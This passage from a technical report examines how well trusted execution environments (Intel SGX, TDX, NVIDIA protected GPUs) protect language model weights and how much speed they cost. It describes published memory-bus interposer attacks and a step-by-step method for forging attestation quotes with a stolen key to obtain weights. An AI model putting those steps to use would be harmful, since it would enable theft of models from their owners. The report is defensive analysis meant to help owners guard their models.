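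More recent work treats the problem like breaking a cipher. According to Spielman and colleagues, Canales-Martínez and others showed in 2024 that they could recover sign information for every neuron in an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters, in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. This is only one step towards a full copy, and the network was thousands of times smaller than a typical language model.

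Part of a language model can leak more easily if the enclave returns too much detail. Before choosing the next token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

s = Wh

The model scores 32,000 possible next words by multiplying its last weight matrix, W, by an internal list of numbers, h. If h contains, say, 4,096 numbers, then W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and the lists of scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. A customer who collects slightly more than 4,096 complete lists of scores can therefore find out the length of h, which is the model's internal size. The customer can also calculate W, except for an unknown 4,096 by 4,096 matrix A, because WA and A⁻¹h would produce exactly the same scores as W and h. W contains about 2% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. The enclave can prevent this calculation by returning only the chosen words.

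An attacker could also combine both methods. Spielman and colleagues suggest putting the layers recovered through a side channel into a new network, keeping them fixed, and training only the remaining layers on the original model's answers. They have not tested this, but it could make a partial leak more useful to an attacker than it appears.

Query limits and a contract that forbids imitation make copying the model slower and more expensive, but a customer who pays for a useful amount of output also gets useful training data. If a cloud host can read other users' prompts and answers through a side channel, it can collect training data without sending or paying for queries, and the owner's quota will not limit it.

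## What physical access to the machine allows

The attacks in the previous section need only software. A host operator who can also open the server can attach equipment to the wires between the processor and the memory modules. On large servers, the data on those wires has no replay protection, and the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that exploit these weaknesses. They undermine the second premise, that nobody can read or usefully alter the data in the memory modules. They also threaten the third, because some extract the keys a machine uses to prove its enclaves are genuine.

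### Four attacks with cheap equipment

Attacks on the memory bus used to be expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues presented Membuster in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. It recorded the memory addresses that an enclave used, which cross the bus unencrypted. These records were more detailed than the page lists in the previous section, but they missed accesses to data already in the processor's caches. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for such equipment. Their own cost less than $1,000, and they say that hobbyists could build it from second-hand parts.

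All four newer attacks use an interposer, a circuit board placed between the processor and the memory module. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one interferes with it. The attacker also has to control the operating system, which a host operator already does. Chuang and colleagues, for example, could observe only a small part of the server's memory, so they changed the kernel to place the data they wanted in that part.

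| Attack | Type | Memory | Intel processors affected | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Passive | DDR4 | Third-generation Xeon Scalable | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Active | DDR4 | Third-generation Xeon Scalable | About $50 | Read and write access to enclave memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive | DDR5 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable, Xeon 6 | Under $1,000 | Keys for forging SGX and TDX quotes |
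| DDRop (2026) | Active | DDR5 | Servers with TDX or Scalable SGX | $159 | Control of TDX virtual machines; no SGX case study |

Buying a newer server does not avoid the problem, because the TEE.fail attack works on both DDR5 hardware and TDX. Intel and AMD published their responses to it on 28 October 2025, six days after Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, wrote that the weaknesses behind Battering RAM did not directly apply to either.

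### What a passive interposer can learn

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the WireTap attack. They used it to extract the key a server uses to sign its SGX quotes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that this took 45 minutes.

The WireTap researchers build a dictionary of ciphertexts whose contents they know, and recognise those ciphertexts when they appear again. This does not break the encryption. A forum post, *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, quotes them as saying that they cannot decrypt arbitrary memory.

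An attacker who can recognise encrypted values can use them to recover a signing key. To sign a quote, the enclave multiplies a known point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, which it processes a few bits at a time. If it takes four bits at a time, it first prepares a table of 16 values, one for each possible group, and then uses one table entry per group. The attacker can calculate the same 16 values, because they do not depend on the secret. An attacker who also knows what each value looks like in encrypted form can see which one the enclave uses. A 256-bit number has 64 groups, so recognising 64 ciphertexts reveals all of it. The attacker can then calculate the signing key from that number and the signature.

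The signing code already ran the same instructions and accessed the same memory addresses regardless of the key, but that defence does not help here because the attacker recognises the data itself.

Chuang and colleagues extended the method to DDR5. They attacked the provisioning certification enclave, the Intel program that certifies a machine's attestation key, and extracted its signing key after observing a single signing operation. The machine was fully patched and had the status "up to date". SGX and TDX both rely on this enclave, so an attacker with the key can forge attestation quotes for either.

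### What an active interposer can change

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the boot-time checks (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker then activates it, and it silently redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls.

SGX encrypts memory with a single key, which makes a replay attack possible. According to Keysight, researchers captured ciphertext from a trusted enclave and replayed it into a new enclave of their own, which could then read the victim's data. Intel acknowledges that the method gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory.

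DDR5 blocks this attack because it sends addresses and commands in a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) introduces another attack, in which an interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old value stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, so the processor treats it as the new one.

Their two case studies on Intel hardware concern TDX, not SGX. When Intel's trusted firmware creates a new page table for a protected virtual machine, it first fills the table with empty entries. The interposer drops these writes, so the table keeps contents that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. From there, the researchers did two things:

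- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the hypervisor copy its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Afterwards they restored the original data, so the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual.
- They replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, so a machine with a back door passed attestation.

There is less evidence for Scalable SGX. De Meulemeester and colleagues list it as a technology that lacks freshness and as a target of DDRop. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) states without qualification that the attack works against it. However, neither case study demonstrates reading data from an enclave or forging an SGX quote. The method for TDX also does not carry over directly, because it corrupts page tables that TDX keeps encrypted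 in memory, whereas SGX leaves the page tables to the kernel and checks every access against separate records.

A dropped write could still harm an SGX enclave. For example, if an enclave lowers a customer's remaining queries from 500 to 499 and the write never arrives, the count stays at 500. More seriously, the interposer might drop the zeros that the processor writes when it adds a page to a running enclave. The page would then keep whatever the previous enclave had left there, perhaps part of a model, and the new enclave could read it because all enclaves share one encryption key. This follows from the published design of Scalable SGX, but the DDRop case studies do not test it. DDRop proves that an attacker can replay data on DDR5 servers, but it does not demonstrate a way to copy weights from an enclave.

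### Taking the weights from memory

With Battering RAM, a customer could copy the decrypted weights page by page. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights fills about 34 million pages, so copying them all might take a long time, but the customer can take as long as necessary.

To steal the weights, the customer often needs only one page of enclave memory, the one that holds the decryption key. If the owner shipped the weights as an encrypted file, that file is already on the customer's disk, and the key is typically 32 bytes long. The enclave has to hold the key in memory while it decrypts the file. It can erase the key afterwards, but the host can pause the enclave before then.

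A customer who can write to the enclave's memory could also wait until the owner has accepted a genuine quote and sent the key, then replace part of the running program with code that copies out the weights. A later quote would still show the approved measurement, because the measurement covers only the code that the kernel loaded before the enclave started.

A passive interposer is less useful for reading the weights themselves, because they are hard to guess a whole block at a time, but it can capture the enclave's private key. Chuang and colleagues extracted the private key from one machine's enclave on the blockchain Secret Network and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validating machines share. They did not need the machine's attestation keys.

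A model owner who encrypts the weights' key to a public key from the enclave relies on the matching private key staying secret. The host carries the encrypted message and can keep a copy to decrypt if it obtains that private key. Using a new key pair for every delivery limits the damage from an old leak, but may not stop an attacker who watches the machine during the delivery. Observing a single signing operation was enough to reveal Intel's certification key, although code that uses its key differently might leak less.

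### Forging a quote with a stolen key

A customer with a stolen certification key does not have to attack the enclave that holds the weights. It can persuade the owner to send them to an ordinary program:

1. The customer extracts the certification key from an up-to-date server.
2. It writes a program that runs outside any enclave and asks the owner for the weights.
3. The owner sends a random challenge.
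4. The program generates a key pair and fills in a report with the approved measurement, the debug flag off, and a hash of the challenge and its own public key.
5. It signs the report with an attestation key that it generated itself, and vouches for that key with the stolen one.
6. The owner checks the quote and encrypts the weights' key to the program's public key.

All six conditions of the acceptance rule hold: the signatures lead to Intel's root key, the measurement is on the owner's list, debug mode appears to be off, the patch status is current, the challenge is fresh, and the public key matches. The owner has made no mistake, but the weights are now in ordinary memory.

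In a demonstration against working software that used Intel TDX rather than SGX, Chuang and colleagues ran the front end of a language model service without hardware protection, and it still passed attestation. The attestation included a check of an NVIDIA graphics processor that was in a different computer.

A key stolen from one machine can expose weights meant for other machines. Stealing weights from memory exposes only the model on that server. With a stolen key, however, an attacker can forge a quote on any computer, because the owner checks the signature and does not see the hardware. Unless the owner restricts which machines it accepts, an attacker can buy one server, extract its key at home, and use the key to request weights meant for the owner's service, even if every server in that service is physically secure.

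Forged attestation is most dangerous for services that start new enclaves automatically. If a key service gives the same model key to every enclave with the right measurement, as in the S3ML design, a forged request looks like a request from a new enclave started to handle extra load. The owner should therefore also require the customer's login credentials, so that a stranger with a stolen attestation key cannot obtain the weights. This would not stop a dishonest customer, who would have both the credentials and the attestation key.

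Intel can revoke a certificate once it knows that someone has stolen the key, but a forged quote does not reveal the theft. A machine also gets a new certification key when its patch level changes, so the stolen key eventually counts as out of date. However, the patch does not change the memory encryption, so the attacker can extract the new key in the same way.

### The key from a Gemini Lake processor

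On 31 March 2026 another researcher, affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies, claimed in a post that he had extracted an SGX key without an interposer. He said he took this "Global Wrapping Key" from a computer with a Gemini Lake processor, one of a line of inexpensive PC chips that Intel sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron. Intel (2026) explains that the wrapping key decrypts the SGX key specific to each device.

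Intel did not deny the extraction, but said the researcher had physical access to computers that lacked current updates and a recommended write protection, which the manufacturer should have turned on before shipping. He used flaws that Intel had already fixed, some dating back to 2017, to unlock the chip's internal debugging functions. According to Intel, the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX.

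The claim has little direct bearing on servers, because none of the affected processors is a Xeon or suitable for a large model. But it matters to an owner whose verifier accepts any genuine SGX machine. If many chips share the wrapping key, as the word "global" suggests, one extraction could help an attacker recover the SGX keys of other Gemini Lake computers and forge quotes in their names. Intel said it would update its certification service for these processors, so a verifier may still encounter them. An owner who serves models from Xeon servers can refuse all other processor types.

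The case also weakens the argument for using an old PC to avoid interposers. The memory encryption in client SGX resists replay and ciphertext dictionaries, but it does not protect against someone who can extract keys from inside the chip.

### Are physical attacks Intel's responsibility?

Intel does not regard any of the interposer attacks as a vulnerability in SGX. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, it refers to the limits it published in 2021. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says that extending the attacks to DDR5 does not change this position. AMD likewise announces no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it excludes physical attacks from what its own technology protects against. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD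 confidential computing defenses*.

There are sound reasons to limit which physical attacks SGX defends against. No processor can withstand every attack by someone with a laboratory and unlimited time, and replay protection for hundreds of gigabytes would use extra memory and slow the machine. Most cloud customers also worry more about hacked software than about technicians using circuit boards to attack the hardware.

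The researchers reply that the line no longer matches the effort an attack takes. When the equipment cost $170,000, a company could reasonably ignore the risk for most data. The risk is harder to ignore when an interposer costs $50 or $159, especially for a model whose training cost millions. Attacks also take less time than they did. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. DDRop needs one short visit to install the interposer, after which the attacker works entirely through software.

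Chuang and colleagues also object to how people use the technology. Intel and AMD expect the data centre operator to provide physical security, but many products use SGX or TDX to avoid having to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it passes attestation, and so rely on a protection that Intel never promised. De Meulemeester and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the manufacturers, since confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider.

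Intel published the limits of its memory encryption, but its exclusion of physical attacks is harder to defend for attestation. Even if a model owner follows Intel's advice and uses only guarded data centres, an attacker with a key from an unguarded server elsewhere can produce a quote that Intel's standard verification accepts as up to date. The verifier therefore also has to know which sites the quotes come from. Intel's statement advises anyone who relies on a platform to understand its physical protection, and suggests that operators identify the certificates of the machines they control, but an owner who checks only for a valid, up-to-date quote would miss that advice.

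### How the risk depends on the host

An intruder who breaks in over the network cannot install an interposer, but can use a key stolen from another machine. After taking over a cloud server, the intruder could use that key to forge a quote in response to the owner's challenge, instead of passing the challenge to the real enclave. The owner can prevent this by accepting only quotes that match a list of its own servers' identifiers, because the stolen key belongs to a machine that is not on the list.

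A cloud provider has both the software control and the physical access that these attacks require, but usually no single employee has both. A technician who can open the server may have no administrator rights, and an administrator may never enter the building. If the provider keeps these roles apart, two employees have to cooperate. This protection is weaker against attackers who can influence the provider from outside. KU Leuven mentions government surveillance as well as maintenance staff, and De Meulemeester and colleagues add interposers planted while a server is in transit. KU Leuven also warns that the attack leaves no trace, so the provider may be unable to tell the owner about it.

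The customer's own server is the hardest case because the same party controls the kernel, can enter the server room and decides who may inspect the machine. A list of approved machines does not help the model owner, since the customer's server has to be on the list for the service to work. The customer can extract the attestation key from that server and forge quotes that carry the right identifier.

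On such a server, the second and third premises both fail if the customer is willing to attack the hardware. The enclave still protects the weights from the customer's ordinary employees and from hackers. That may be enough if the customer is a hospital with a reputation to lose, but not if the customer has a strong reason to steal the model or a government could compel it to cooperate.

### Accepting only known machines

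Recording each server's identifier at installation defends against diversion attacks and also against signing keys that strangers extract from other servers. Intel's certificate ties each signing key to its server's identifier, so a stolen key can forge only quotes that carry the identifier of the server it came from.

A list kept by hand becomes impractical when a cloud provider has thousands of servers and replaces some every week. *TEE Anchor*, by Sakurai, instead has the provider read the identifier from each server's Intel certificate and sign its own certificate for that identifier. When a quote arrives, the owner verifies it as usual, then checks that the provider has signed a certificate for the same identifier. If the provider sells a server or suspects an attack, it can revoke its certificate for that server without waiting for Intel.

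Sakurai tested TEE Anchor with SGX on Microsoft's cloud, where the extra check took about 5.5 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time needed to load a model. Intel's attestation software includes a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsements, but this mechanism covers only SGX and TDX, while TEE Anchor also supports AMD's and Arm's technologies. An owner who uses only Intel servers has little security reason to prefer either, because both use the same idea.

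The endorsement proves which organisation manages a machine, but not that the organisation guards it well. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own servers from the threat model. TEE Anchor is therefore useful when the model owner trusts a cloud provider's physical security, but nearly useless against a customer who runs the server, because the customer would be endorsing its own machine.

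If someone extracts a server's key before the owner adds the server to the list, the key will still work afterwards. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's SGX keys at deployment, which should be routine for second-hand servers and any that spent time in an unsecured warehouse.

Other schemes try to verify where a machine is instead of who manages it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, maintains a shared register of processor identifiers and machine locations. Its members may have to visit a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve each addition. This suits networks whose members do not trust one another. A model owner with a contract and a known customer can get the same information more simply by sending someone to inspect the site.

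A related proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, ties the quote to a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud provider has certified. Reading from that chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures that Sakurai cites. The delay hardly matters when keys are delivered only occasionally, but the model owner also has to worry about attacks on the chip.

### Guarded sites and tamper-evident servers

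The most direct remedy is to keep the attacker away from the server. If the customer does not have to own the building, the server can stand in a locked cage at a data centre that neither party controls alone. The customer may accept this if it is concerned about connection speed or which country its data stays in, but it will not if its rules forbid the data to leave its premises.

If a server has to stay with the customer, the model owner can use seals, locked cabinets and cameras, but these help only if someone responds quickly to signs of tampering. If an inspector finds a broken seal six months after someone opened the case, that person may have copied the weights long before.

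The model owner can watch for restarts as a sign of physical tampering. To fit an interposer, the customer normally has to switch off the server and remove a memory module. This erases the decrypted weights, and unless the enclave has sealed the key on the local disk, it must request the key from the owner again. Each request therefore warns the owner that someone may have opened the server. After an unexplained restart, the owner can withhold the key until an inspector has checked the seals or a camera recording.

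This procedure works only if the server was clean at the start, so the model owner has to inspect it before the first delivery. It is also expensive for a hospital whose server restarts after every power cut or security update. The model owner could agree on fixed maintenance dates with the customer and have an inspector present on those days.

Software is a poor substitute for physically inspecting the machine, because an SGX attestation quote contains no information about what is plugged into the memory slots. The earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow down the memory bus, which a careful administrator might have noticed. DDRop runs at full speed, and its small board takes minutes to install.

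### Better memory encryption

Intel recommends its optional cryptographic-integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But the third-generation processors on which researchers demonstrated that attack lack it, and on newer processors the mode does not stop a passive interposer from recognising repeated ciphertext.

It may also protect SGX less than TDX. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that the mode prevents tampering between virtual machines with different encryption keys, but not within memory encrypted with a single key. All SGX enclaves on a machine share one key, so the tags would probably not stop an attacker's enclave from reading old data that another enclave wrote at the same address. The owner should still ask for the mode where it is available, because it makes other kinds of tampering harder.

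A complete solution needs memory encryption that never repeats a ciphertext and rejects old data. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot make this change to existing processors through microcode, so any fix would require a new generation of processors. Only one more generation with SGX is planned, Diamond Rapids in 2027. Tom's Hardware lists trusted connections to other devices, post-quantum cryptography and improved attestation among Intel's plans for TDX, but no replay protection for memory. An owner who buys an SGX server now should assume its memory will remain open to these attacks for as long as the server is in use.

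## Running real models: speed, accelerators and protected virtual machines

A model owner who accepts the remaining risks still needs the enclave to run the model quickly and have enough memory to hold it. Published slowdowns range from a few per cent to a factor of 28, mainly because researchers tested very different machines.

### Where the time goes

Each call from an enclave to the operating system takes extra time because the processor must leave and re-enter the enclave. This matters little for a language model, which spends nearly all its time on arithmetic. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a call Gramine only partly supports can slow a program considerably.

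Encrypted memory costs more, because the processor has to decrypt everything it reads from the memory modules. Since a language model reads nearly all its weights for each token, the time per token for a single user is at least

t = M / B

where M is the size of the weights and B the speed at which the processor can read memory. A server processor with eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory reads at most about 307 GB per second, so a model with 14 GB of weights needs at least 46 milliseconds per token even without protection. Encryption slows these reads a little. If the program answers several users at once (a batch), it can use each weight it reads for all of them, so the extra delay matters less.

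The third source of slowdown is paging, which happens when the model does not fit in the EPC. The program also has to read, decrypt and check the weights file before it can answer its first query.

### Small models on PCs

Paging and loading are the main sources of delay on PCs with client SGX. In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis ran image classifiers in an enclave on a Core i7-7700 processor, which has about 100 MB of usable enclave memory. Their software took up 59 MB, leaving about 41 MB for the model.

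The researchers compared the enclave with the same software running outside it, with the models already in memory. The largest model, EfficientNet V2, has a 451 MB file and needs about 530 MB of memory to run. It took 3.65 times as long inside the enclave as outside. Other large models took 2.15 to 2.38 times as long. The researchers attribute the delay mainly to paging.

The paper's stated maximum of 3.65 excludes the time taken to load the model. Loading and decrypting a large model for each request multiplied the enclave's time by a further 3.84 to 6.2. For EfficientNet V2, this means roughly 18 to 28 seconds per image, compared with 1.75 seconds for an unprotected program that also loads the model from disk.

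InferONNX reduces this delay by cutting the model into pieces that each fit in the EPC, then loading and running them one after another. EfficientNet V2 needs 77 pieces and runs about four times faster this way. The method does not help when a single step of the calculation is too large for the EPC.

*Trusted Yet Flexible* (Steiakakis and Vasiliadis, 2026) tested a system written in Python on the same type of processor. When the largest model was already in memory, it took 1.96 seconds inside the enclave and 0.99 seconds outside. When the program had to load the model from disk, it took 25.4 seconds inside the enclave, 28 times as long as the 0.9 seconds it took outside.

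Python and its libraries take up about 200 MB, twice the usable enclave memory, but the program rarely uses most of that while it runs a model. On the largest model, the Python system slowed down by 97%, compared with 265% for a version in Rust, a language that usually produces faster programs. Steiakakis and Vasiliadis suggest that the Python system reuses its memory more efficiently, but they did not isolate the cause. Their result suggests that an owner need not rewrite a program in a low-level language to make it fast in an enclave.

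On these machines, the owner should keep the model loaded between requests. Neither system is a good guide to how language models run on servers, where the EPC is thousands of times larger and paging is usually unnecessary.

### Language models on server processors

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich made the most useful measurements of server SGX, using hardware that Intel provided. They ran Meta's Llama 2 language models on fifth-generation Xeon processors. They used Gramine for SGX and a protected virtual machine running ordinary Linux for TDX, and compared both with the same server without protection or virtualisation.

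SGX added an overhead of 4.8% to 6.2% to a model with 7 billion parameters running on one processor, and TDX added 5.5% to 10.7%. An ordinary virtual machine without protection already added 1.8% to 5.4%, so virtualisation accounts for much of the difference between TDX and SGX. The model ran on software that uses AMX, a part of recent Xeon processors that speeds up matrix multiplication. Without such software, it would have run at half the speed or less.

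With two processors, SGX's overhead rose to as much as 230%, and TDX's to between 12% and 24%. SGX presents all enclave memory to the program as a single block, so the program may put all the weights in memory attached to one processor. The other processor then has to fetch them over the encrypted link between the two. For a model that needs 194 GB, one processor with a 512 GB EPC is therefore a better choice than two with 128 GB each, even though the model fits in either configuration.

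The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token, about reading speed. By the formula above, reading 140 GB of weights takes at least 0.46 seconds on one processor, or 0.23 seconds if two share the work perfectly. An unprotected processor has the same limit, so encryption is not the main obstacle. Storing the weights in 4 bits each would reduce the minimum to about 0.11 seconds on one processor.

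A graphics processor (GPU) has much faster memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured about 2,880 GB per second on an NVIDIA B300 with its protection switched on. At that speed, the B300 can read the 14 GB model in about 5 milliseconds instead of 46. GPUs also do far more arithmetic per second, which matters when many people use a model at once.

Server processors can still be cheaper for small models with few users. Chrapek and colleagues estimated that a protected H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, cost up to twice as much per token as a Xeon with TDX for small batches. The Xeon's advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128 or with longer prompts. SGX might therefore suit a hospital that runs a small model for a few doctors, but a company that serves a large model to thousands of employees needs GPUs.

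### Splitting a model between an enclave and a GPU

SGX protects only the processor. If an enclave sends weights to an ordinary GPU, the host operator can read them there. Before GPUs had their own protection, researchers tried to split the work so that the enclave did the sensitive part and an unprotected GPU did the rest.

In Slalom, a 2018 design, the GPU does the large matrix multiplications. For a layer that computes Wx, the enclave picks a list of random numbers r and computes Wr in advance. It then sends x + r to the GPU, which returns W(x + r), and subtracts Wr to get Wx. The host sees x + r but not x.

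The enclave can also check the GPU's answer cheaply. It picks a second random list s and computes z = sᵀW in advance, then tests whether

sᵀy = zx

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this test takes 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass.

Slalom thus protects the user's input and the correctness of the result, but it does not hide W, because the GPU needs W to do the multiplication. If the host operator controls the GPU, Slalom cannot keep the layers that run there confidential, although Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis describe Slalom as keeping the model confidential.

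Later designs tried to protect the weights by keeping only the most sensitive layers in the enclave. Soter, for example, runs those layers in SGX and the others on a GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, examined such designs and found that attackers could use the exposed part to steal the model effectively and to learn whether particular records had been in its training data. They also found it difficult to divide a model in a way that was both secure and fast.

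*TEESlice* (2024) attributes the problem to developers training the whole model on private data before dividing it, which left private information even in the supposedly harmless layers. Many private models start from a public one, and an attacker who has that public model can use it to interpret the exposed layers.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the model before training. The GPU gets only public weights, which never change, and the developer trains small additional parts that stay in the protected environment. They report that this is as secure as running the entire model in that environment, with less than a tenth of the overhead.

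This suits a company that has adapted a public model to its own data, but not the developer of a proprietary model trained from scratch, which has no public weights to put on the GPU. The study of precomputed noise mentioned earlier showed that disguising the private weights is also risky, so for a large proprietary model the GPU itself needs protection.

### A protected virtual machine joined to a GPU

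NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, and extended it in the Blackwell generation. The mode requires the GPU's driver to run inside a protected virtual machine on the main processor. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), companies that offer computing power on decentralized networks often pair Intel TDX with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs.

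The GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory, and it cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. To send weights or a prompt to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it. Answers return in the same way.

The model owner has to verify both chips before releasing the key to the weights. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, describe the procedure:

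1. The virtual machine obtains a TDX quote, which covers the software it started with. An Intel quoting enclave signs it, as with SGX.
2. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number.
3. The GPU returns a signed report with this number and measurements of its own state.
4. A verifier checks the GPU's certificates, makes sure NVIDIA has not revoked them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
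5. If the quote and the report are both acceptable, a key service releases the secrets.

In their test, attesting both chips took about 1.2 seconds. They had to skip some checks because they used a pre-production system and the verifier did not recognise all the GPU's measurements. The owner must also check that the GPU in the report is the one attached to the virtual machine, since the TEE.fail researchers passed attestation with a GPU in another computer.

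### How much speed a protected GPU loses

Recent measurements vary widely. Each compares a protected GPU with an unprotected one of the same type.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.4–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, TDX | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35–63% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, TDX | Several, 26–35 billion | 13–28% |

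The GPU's arithmetic barely slows down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on the B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication with the processor, so its size depends on how often the inference software sends data or commands.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, worked out the cost of a single command. On one B200 GPU, each command took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. A common inference program sent about 185 commands for each step, in which it generates one token for every user in the batch. If f is the extra time per step and t the normal time, the lost share of throughput is

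L = f / (t + f)

In their test, f was 2.28 milliseconds and t was 4.51 milliseconds, so L was 34%. With a larger model or batch, t might be 50 milliseconds, and L would be only 4% for the same f. This explains much of the loss that Schambach and colleagues measured, since they used a small model on a fast GPU and their loss fell as the batch grew.

Software can also reduce f by combining many commands into one and waiting for data in the background. With such changes, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1% on a single GPU. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, they measured a loss of about 1.5% on four B200 GPUs and 3% on eight. The loss was larger on eight because the GPUs exchange more data, which they must encrypt. With short answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14%.

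Yin and Wang recovered part of the lost speed by turning off one default setting. With it on, their program tried to copy results while preparing the next step, which saves time on an ordinary GPU but wastes it on a protected one. Turning it off raised throughput on the protected GPU from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected GPU with the setting on reached 4,522.

They also found that a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds to load with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for protected GPUs. If the owner delivers the key again after every restart, the customer has to wait for the model to load each time.

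Both papers on Blackwell come from companies that sell confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. The low losses show what careful tuning can achieve, but an owner with standard software should expect losses closer to those in the table. The only reliable figure comes from testing the exact model and software the customer will use, with the customer's typical requests.

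### SGX and TDX compared

| | SGX enclave on a server | TDX virtual machine with protected GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | Processor, Intel's enclaves, inference program, usually a library operating system | Processor, Intel's TDX software and enclaves, complete operating system, inference program, GPU and its driver |
| Changes to software | Few with a library operating system, many for a hand-written enclave | Usually none, but tuning improves speed |
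| Memory for the model | Up to 512 GB per processor, slow across two | About 183 GB per B200, or 1.5 TB for eight |
| Attestation | Intel's quote | Intel's quote and NVIDIA's report for each GPU |
| Largest practical language model | Roughly 7 billion parameters at 16 bits, more at 4 bits | Hundreds of billions |

SGX's main advantage is the small amount of software the owner has to trust. Intel still makes this argument in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, where AnandP describes SGX as having the smallest trust boundary of any data centre technology of this kind. Running a Python program with Gramine loses part of that advantage, but a TDX virtual machine also contains a full Linux kernel and any services the developer leaves running.

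One of those services can undo the protection. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many servers, whose administrator can open a command line inside a running virtual machine with full privileges. The processor cannot prevent this, because the access comes from software inside the protected area. The researchers added a kernel module that measures the inference program, released keys only to that program, and disabled the functions for copying its memory. These changes did not measurably slow the model. An owner who supplies the whole virtual machine can take the simpler step of leaving out remote administration. The owner also has to encrypt the virtual machine's disk, whereas Gramine encrypts an enclave's files automatically.

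Servers with several GPUs add another gap. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, software on the host programs the switches that connect the GPUs. The customer's virtual machine can check that the connections work, but attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets up. Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs, which limits what a dishonest host can learn from rerouting it. On the H100 this traffic is unencrypted, so someone with physical access to the server might be able to read it.

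TDX still has the weaknesses described in the last two sections, since SparSEEty, TEE.fail and DDRop all work against it. The host cannot follow the GPU's calculations by watching memory pages, but the key that decrypts the weights still passes through the virtual machine's memory on the Xeon server, where a physical attack could expose it.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that they do, and that the H100 does not. Yin and Wang, who tested Blackwell, say that it protects its memory with access controls and not encryption. Their speed measurements fit that description but do not prove it. GPU memory of this type is inside the chip package, so an attacker cannot simply insert an interposer as on a removable memory module. Even so, a model owner worried about physical attacks should ask NVIDIA whether the exact GPU encrypts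 its memory instead of assuming that it does.

### TDX Connect

Intel's TDX Connect lets a GPU or another device read a virtual machine's private memory directly. Data no longer has to pass through shared memory, a step that causes much of the slowdown on protected GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, describes three standards behind TDX Connect. SPDM lets the processor authenticate the device and agree on keys, IDE encrypts the link between them, and TDISP controls when the device may join or leave the protected environment. Once the virtual machine accepts a device, that device becomes part of the virtual machine's trusted computing base.

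The processor, the host operating system and the device all have to support this. In 2025 Intel announced that many Xeon 6 processors had the necessary hardware. AnandP expected the rest to be ready later that year at the earliest, and wrote that NVIDIA planned support for Blackwell.

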